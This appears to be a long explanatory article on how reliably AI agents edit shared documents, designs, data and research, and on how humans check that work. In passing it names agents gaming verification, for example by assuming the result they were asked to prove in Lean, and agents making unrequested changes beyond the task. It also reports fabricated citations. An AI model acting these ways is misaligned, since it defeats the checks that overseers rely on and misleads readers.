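The three best models in the test corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. The models did much better on code, with 17 of the 19 completing the Python tasks essentially without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains.

### Why the errors were sparse but severe

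The 25% loss is an average, and individual documents lost more or less than that. Severe failures, which Laban and colleagues defined as a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip, caused about 80% of the total damage. Between them, models often restored a document almost perfectly. The stronger models had severe failures later and in fewer round trips, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

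Occasional checks are unreliable when a single edit can ruin a document. If one edit in 20 does so, a person who reads every fifth edit has a 20% chance of reading the damaging one. VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* sensibly concludes that people should review the work as it proceeds, not just at the end.

The best models' errors are also harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced mistakes. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, a data scientist recommends word-count checks for documents that shouldn't change. A word count would catch a missing page but not a wrong number.

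Larger documents degraded more. A token is a word or piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two edits and by 3.6 points after 20.

Each set of documents also included distractors, files on a related subject that the task didn't need. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after 20. A short test would therefore make large documents and irrelevant files look nearly harmless.

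Giving models tools to run code and to read and write files made the results worse by an average of six points across the four models tested. Philippe Laban told VentureBeat that models couldn't reliably write programs to edit so many kinds of file, so they rewrote whole files instead. He recommends narrower tools, such as one that only moves entries within a ledger.

### What the study does not claim

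Microsoft's follow-up to the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking between them. It doesn't measure task completion, user satisfaction, or how useful AI is at work. The researchers used simple tools, and commercial systems may add checks that prevent some of the damage. Microsoft puts the loss for strong models at 19–34% over 20 edits, and at under 1% for Python.

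Those figures are shares of the content. IT Brew reported something different, that the leading models corrupted data about a quarter of the time.

The method can also miss errors. If a model puts a train ticket in the office supplies file and later merges the files, it gets a perfect score because the ledger is complete again, even though the accountant who used the separate files had the wrong totals. Few people would ask for ten splits and ten merges of the same ledger, either. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to an ordinary office, but the finding that rare, large errors build up unnoticed probably applies more widely.

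### Newer agents in Word and other office files

Scores on this test rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, and Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if this pace continues. Later studies of newer agents mostly test single requests.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent systems on 642 editing tasks in Word. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1%, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people. The other systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. The test checks how Word interprets the result, so an agent that types bullet characters instead of creating a real list fails, even though the page looks right.

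On tasks that combined several edits, Opus 5 passed 84.4% and people passed 69.4%. Opus 5 also rarely made changes that nobody had asked for. Park and colleagues attributed one of its 59 incorrect documents to an unrequested change and about four to changes to the wrong object. But their test documents were short and artificial, and they checked only the surrounding content that each edit was likely to disturb.

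Agents had more trouble with real documents. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) reset the formatting of one object in a document and asked agents to work out from the rest what it should look like. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, getting 40.7% of tasks fully correct, compared with 34.0% for people. It left everything else the researchers checked intact in 89.6% of tasks. If each edit carried the same independent risk, only about a third of documents would get through ten edits without damage elsewhere.

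The hardest tests involve several linked files. Wu and Wu tested three commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex, on 50 tasks that each involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. The agents delivered files that opened in at least 92% of cases, but none of their work passed the automatic checks, in which a single missed requirement counted as failure. Nobody reviewed the verdicts by hand, so the checks may have rejected some acceptable work.

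Unwanted changes can be small. Codex made the requested change in all 50 of the easier tasks, but in eight spreadsheets a hidden worksheet became visible. A reviewer who looked only at the edited cells would have missed this, and a hidden worksheet may contain private data such as salaries.

None of these results shows how agents behave when people are working on the same file. *DocOps* (2026), which found that agents do much worse as document tasks get longer, explicitly leaves out collaborative editing.

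### Keeping an agent's edits separate

The simplest way to gate changes to a document is to let the agent suggest them but not make them. In Google Docs, someone with permission only to comment can still propose edits, so a team could give its agent an account with that permission. Word's tracked changes work similarly if the agent uses them. If it doesn't, Berg can let it work on a copy and have Word mark the differences.

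| | Code in Git | Shared document | Figma design file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate an agent's work | Branch or fork | Suggestions, tracked changes or a copy | Branch, on larger plans |
| See who made it | Account or name on the commit | Account or name on the suggestion | Account in the version history |
| Reverse it | Revert the commit | Reject the suggestion, or restore an earlier version | Discard the branch, or restore an earlier version |

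In all three, an agent working through Ruiz's account will usually appear as Ruiz. The author's name on a tracked change in Word is also text in the file, so software that writes the file can enter any name.

Undoing an agent's edit is harder in a document than in Git. Rejecting a suggestion removes only that suggestion, but once the edit is part of the text, restoring yesterday's version also removes what everyone else has written since, and somebody has to put it back. Suggestions carry a risk too, because a button that accepts them all lets a tired editor approve 80 changes as easily as eight. Teams could ask agents to suggest changes to numbers, dates and conditions separately from changes to wording.

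People on a project also have to tell an agent what a request allows it to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls writes outside what the user authorized "collateral damage", and gives the example of an agent that moves one calendar event and also notifies people who had nothing to do with it. A test for such damage has to specify which objects and fields the agent may change and whether it may notify anyone, and it is useful to specify these in an ordinary request too.

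Structured documents can have something close to tests. After an agent splits a ledger by type of expense, a short program can check that the parts add up to the original total and that no entry is missing. Laban suggests that companies build their own version of DELEGATE-52 from reversible tasks, a program that reads their documents, and a measure of similarity. His team found existing software to read the documents in 30 of the 52 domains. Building one would be worthwhile for a bank's ledgers, but probably not for a handbook that changes twice a year.

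### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia shows how a huge shared document can work when most edits appear immediately and other editors check them afterwards. Every page keeps its full history, and anyone can undo an edit, though they may have to do it by hand if later edits changed the same passage.

This depends on bad edits taking about as long to make as to remove, but AI has made them faster to make than to remove. In March 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles. People may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content, and to help with translation, under separate rules. Administrators can also quickly delete pages that show clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its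 user.

The guideline doesn't let editors punish someone just for writing like a chatbot. They need further evidence, and should check whether the text follows Wikipedia's other rules. This precaution is sensible because even a good detector would wrongly flag many people.

Agents that edit by themselves also fall under Wikipedia's older rules for bots. An operator needs approval before running a bot on articles, and administrators can block bots that run without it. Wikipedia can enforce these rules, and its rules on how people may write, only when somebody notices a violation. Editions in other languages make their own rules.

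### When the EU lets an editor replace a label

The European Union's AI Act relies more on someone being responsible for the text. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, an organization that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

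A newspaper that publishes an AI summary of a court ruling would have to label it, unless an editor reviews the summary and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception for reviewed text doesn't extend to deepfakes, the realistic fake images, audio and video that the same paragraph covers. The rule doesn't apply to a staff handbook, because nobody publishes it to inform the public.

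This is close to the choice Debian's developers made, and it has the same weakness. The article doesn't specify how carefully the editor has to read. An editor who skims the summary may miss a wrong figure, which then reaches readers without a label to make them suspicious, although they do know whom to complain to.

### One edit to a component, sixty changed screens

Design files pose a separate problem because editing one element can change others. In Figma, designers can turn an element such as a button into a component and use linked copies of it, called instances, throughout a design. If they change the component's color, every instance changes too, except those that someone has given a different color.

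Suppose the calendar app's Save button appears on 60 screens, and Ruiz asks an agent to make it wider on the settings screen. If the agent widens the shared component, the other 59 buttons get wider too, and some may cover the text beside them. The edit changes only one object, so it looks small in a list of changes.

The agent could also make the opposite mistake and draw a new button that looks right but isn't linked to the component, much like typing bullet characters into Word instead of using a list. Nobody would notice until the company changed its colors and that button stayed blue.

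Figma controls component changes better between files than within one. When a team shares components through a library, a change reaches another file only after someone publishes it and someone working on that file accepts the update. Within a single file, a change to a component takes effect at once. Teams could reasonably let agents edit instances freely, but have them change components only on a branch and leave publishing to a person.

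Reviewers could then compare pictures of all 60 screens before and after the change. Software can find the pixels that differ, but someone still has to decide which differences matter, and AI may not be much help. Ding and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 pages from Word documents before and after a formatting change and asked it to pick out what had changed from a list of 81 properties. It found only 35% of the changes and often missed subtle ones such as line spacing.

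There is very little evidence on agents in design files. In a small extension of DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues tested nine image models on chains of edits to pictures, and the best kept only about 30% of the original after 20 edits. Those models generate pictures, whereas an agent working in Figma can change the width of one button and leave every other object alone, so its errors may look more like those in a structured text file. Researchers could test this by giving agents real component libraries and counting the screens that each request wrongly changes.

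## How shared research is checked when AI contributes

Some claims in a research paper are much easier to check than others. A computer can confirm many mathematical results, whether a person or an AI produced them. But a claim about what earlier studies found, or what a set of patient records shows, depends on sources, data and judgment.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026, is one of the easiest kinds of result to check. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials (expressions such as $x^2y + 3z$) can be reversed by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Alpöge used the AI model Claude Fable to find a map in three variables for which this fails. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output, since no map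 can send one output back to two inputs. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does this with a short piece of code. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that other people published independent checks on the day of the announcement.

### How strangers can work on one proof

Most proofs are too long to check with a quick calculation. A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof step by step, after someone has written it in the program's own language. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians now use most with AI.

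*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains why people who use Lean can accept proofs from strangers. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each deduction against a few basic rules. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs, and mistakes there can't let a false proof through because the kernel still has to check the result. A contributor can therefore get a proof from a colleague, a search program or an AI model. If the kernel accepts it, the proof is correct unless the kernel has a bug, which is rare.

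Bolan and colleagues needed this because more than 50 people, many of whom didn't know one another, were working on over 22 million small problems. The problems concerned laws that an operation on two things might obey, such as the commutative law, $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$, and the associative law, $(x \diamond y) \diamond z = x \diamond (y \diamond z)$. For every ordered pair among 4,694 such laws, the contributors had to determine whether an operation that obeys the first must also obey the second.

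One counterexample is enough to show that a commutative operation need not be associative. Suppose $x \diamond y$ is the average of $x$ and $y$. This operation is commutative, but $(0 \diamond 0) \diamond 4 = 2$ while $0 \diamond (0 \diamond 4) = 1$, so it isn't associative.

The project ran from September 2024 to April 2025. Computers did most of the easy work. A search through small operations took 165 hours of processor time and found 524 that together disproved about 13.6 million implications. Other programs searched for proofs. People suggested new methods, turned rough arguments into detailed plans and wrote proofs in Lean. Perhaps two dozen of the counterexamples needed special constructions. The hardest took several months, and several people wrote just over 4,000 lines of Lean for it.

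Contributors formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 counterexamples, under 3% of the total, and the rest followed from these. For example, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C.

The project organized the work like a software project:

1. An organizer posted a task, often after a discussion in the project's chat.
2. A contributor claimed it with a comment. An automated script made sure that only one person held each task at a time.
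3. The contributor opened a pull request with a proof.
4. Continuous integration ran Lean and two further checkers, and other people reviewed the request.
5. If everything passed, a maintainer merged it.

The additional checkers mattered because Lean lets a user assume a statement without proof. An agent could exploit this by assuming the result it was supposed to prove, so the project allowed only a short list of trusted assumptions. Polymath, an earlier style of online collaboration, relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions. Bolan and colleagues thought that would be impossible at the project's scale.

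### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but only a person can confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Suppose a contributor tries to define commutativity and makes a typing mistake:

```
def Commutes (G : Type) (op : G → G → G) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y : G, op x y = op x y

theorem every_operation_commutes (G : Type) (op : G → G → G) :
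    Commutes G op := fun x y => rfl
```

The second line should end in `op y x`. As written, the definition requires only that `op x y` equal itself, which `rfl` proves immediately. Lean would accept this theorem, and its name suggests that every operation is commutative. But subtraction isn't, because 3 − 2 and 2 − 3 are different. Any later proof that relied on this definition would be valid but misleading.

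The project's maintainers therefore had to review definitions and statements as well as the programs used outside Lean. These programs extended the proved results to the remaining implications, and a mistake in one could have produced a wrong answer from correct proofs. Bolan and colleagues regret starting with too few maintainers. The project developed its own theory of one algebraic structure before anyone realized that Lean's library already had it, and by then replacing the project's version seemed too much work.

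Formal checking has the same limits when AI writes nearly everything. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones on random data. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean proof. Two independent implementations of Lean checked the final theorems. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture, and one theorem relies on an earlier result that nobody had formalized. David Turturean, who built the system that ran the model, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness.

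That leaves a human reader much less to check than the whole proof, but a mistake there would do the most damage. When the same AI writes both the statement and the proof, someone who knows the subject should read the statement before relying on the result.

### Why Lean's library wants more than a correct proof

Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that most Lean projects build on. Its contributors can use AI, but the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks them to name the tools and explain how they used them. They must also be able to vouch for all the code and understand everything an AI wrote. Each change must pass continuous integration and be approved by a maintainer.

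The guide says that AI-written code was still far below the library's standard in March 2026, and that reaching the standard requires writing Lean by hand. It tells people who don't want to learn to do this that their pull requests take more of maintainers' effort than they are worth. The library already had almost 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025.

The library has these rules even though its software can verify every proof, because its maintainers also care whether a theorem is general enough for other people to use, fits what is already there and will be easy to update. The Equational Theories Project needed each answer only once, so it could accept an ugly proof. The March judgment may be out of date, because AI has become much better at mathematics since then. But the famous results AI has proved with Lean don't show that its code would suit a library.

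A correct proof can also be very hard to learn from. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day in October 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some had Lean certificates but that people had understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on a problem that one of the papers solved. She found the paper impossible to read without AI's help and complained that its citations were "often irrelevant and confusing".

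RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who similarly complains that human understanding matters as well as correctness and that AI is sometimes very bad at providing it. The Zig and Linux kernel projects make the same argument about code, but it is stronger for proofs, because many people read a proof for its ideas, while a user of the calendar program only needs the totals to be right.

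### Fabricated citations in accepted papers

Moshkovitz's complaint about citations concerns claims that Lean does not check. Lean can certify a theorem in a paper whose introduction misdescribes earlier work, because its kernel checks only the formal proof.

The easiest of these errors to count are references that cite nonexistent papers or contain invented details. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 such references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes AI detectors, had scanned 4,841 accepted papers with software and had people check each flagged reference. The 100 references were in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those 53 papers.

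Papers in other fields also cite work that doesn't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education. At one conference in that field, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

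The biggest counts of fabricated citations come from two studies that *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares. Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that four other collections gained about 147,000 fabricated citations in 2025. The totals differ so much partly because the first is a count of confirmed cases in one field and the second is an estimate for several.

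The increase since 2023 makes AI a likely cause of many of these, but not all. Topaz and colleagues point out that businesses selling fake papers and authors who manipulate citations could also be responsible.

Reviewers understandably miss references to papers that don't exist. The biomedical papers had about 50 references each, so a reviewer who spent two minutes looking up each one would need an hour and 40 minutes before judging the research. Software can do most of this checking, so journals have little excuse for leaving it to volunteers. Citations to real papers that don't support the claim are harder to detect, because someone has to read the papers.

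### One wrong number, from draft to trial

Suppose Ana Ruiz writes a paper on whether calendar reminders reduce missed medical appointments. Her agent adds a sentence saying that reminders cut missed appointments by 30%, and cites a paper with a real title but the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* also found this kind of error. The cited paper reported a reduction of 10%.

A coauthor notices that the names are wrong and corrects them. The reference now passes any automated check, but the sentence still contains the 30% figure, and the only visible sign that nobody had read the source is gone.

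Reviewers accept the paper. Wei Lin cites its 30% figure in a survey of the field, and Tom Berg uses the survey to plan a trial. Berg expects reminders to reduce missed appointments from 20% to 14%, so he recruits about 610 patients for each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If reminders actually reduce missed appointments only to 18%, he would need about 6,000 per group. In that case, his trial will probably find no clear effect, and people may conclude that reminders don't work.

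Ruiz eventually corrects her paper, but the error remains in Lin's survey and Berg's trial because they had already incorporated it, as happened with the billing fault. Berg could have avoided it by reading the original study, and Ruiz could have asked her agent for the exact passage behind each number. Nobody seems to have measured how often later papers repeat fabricated citations or the claims attached to them, so it's unclear how much damage they do. Researchers could find out by checking the papers that cite the 53 NeurIPS papers.

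### When an agent changes the data or the analysis

Data and analysis code fall between the two kinds of claim, because a computer can repeat the calculation but someone has to judge whether it was the right one.

Suppose Berg has records of 1,000 appointments: 800 that patients attended, 150 marked as missed and 50 left blank. The blanks come from a clinic that leaves the field empty when a patient doesn't come, so patients missed 200 appointments, or 20%. Berg asks an agent to tidy the analysis, and it drops the incomplete records. The calculated rate of missed appointments falls to 150 out of 950, or 15.8%.

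Running the new script again will give 15.8% every time. A rerun can show whether the published number came from the published code and data, which exposes mistyped figures, missing files and results from an older version. But it repeats any mistake in the code.

A version record helps more, because Berg can run the old script on the same data and get 20%, which shows that the agent's change caused the difference. He can then see that the new script removes 50 records, all from one clinic. If the agent had also edited the data file, Berg would need to run each version of the script on each version of the data to find out which change mattered.

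This works only if the original data still exist. The models tested on DELEGATE-52 sometimes damaged files badly in a single edit, so it makes sense to give agents read-only access to raw data and have them write scripts that produce a cleaned copy. A recorded hash of the raw file would reveal any change, even to one digit.

Reruns and version records cannot show whether the clinic's records were accurate. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, the chief executive of Physical Superintelligence made a similar point about physics, where researchers have to confirm computed results by experiment.

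### Credit when the ideas came from AI

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest total length. For example, it could join a group of towns with the least cable. Their method for finding one takes time proportional to the size of the network and uses no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades, but the best earlier ones either used randomness or took very slightly longer.

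Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers who said the main ideas behind their result were "entirely generated by AI", with very little intellectual input from people. They used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and described their own work as carefully verifying the result, then simplifying and clarifying it.

Readers normally learn from an author list both who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes. In this paper those are different, as readers can see from the statement. Without it, a hiring committee would reasonably have credited the three researchers with the discovery. The announcement of the Jacobian counterexample similarly credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

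Medical journals and arXiv, the site where many researchers post papers before peer review, don't accept AI systems as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires each author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. Khanna, Putterman and Song would probably meet such a standard, because checking and rewriting a difficult proof is substantial work, but someone who typed a question into a chatbot and posted the answer probably wouldn't.

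arXiv puts more weight on responsibility. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that each author is fully responsible for a paper's entire contents, however they were generated. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them. A moderator has to flag the case and a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

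This is stricter than the Linux kernel's rule, which makes one submitter responsible for a patch. A statistician could presumably be banned for a fake reference that a coauthor's agent put in the introduction. That gives coauthors a good reason to check one another's work, but checking everything is unrealistic in large groups. The Equational Theories Project's paper has 34 authors, and none of them could have checked millions of results by hand. Lean made it much easier for them to share responsibility for the proofs, but not for the rest of the paper.

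### Two papers a month

Bans deal with papers that contain obvious mistakes. arXiv's moderators also have too many papers to read. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests.

On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count toward the limit because someone had to review them. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools. According to The Insider (2026), Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

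A paper with several authors counts only against the uploader's limit, so five coauthors could still post ten papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns. A continued rise in total submissions won't prove that the limit has failed, because they might have risen faster without it, and the authors Dietterich had in mind may be sending fewer.

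The limit is also the same however easy a paper is to check. One person would need more than 15 years to post OpenAI's 372 results, even though some have Lean certificates. arXiv could reasonably exempt papers whose main theorem a proof assistant has verified, as long as a named person confirms that the formal statement is the right one. Moderators would still have to decide whether each theorem was worth posting, because an agent can produce many correct theorems that nobody needs.
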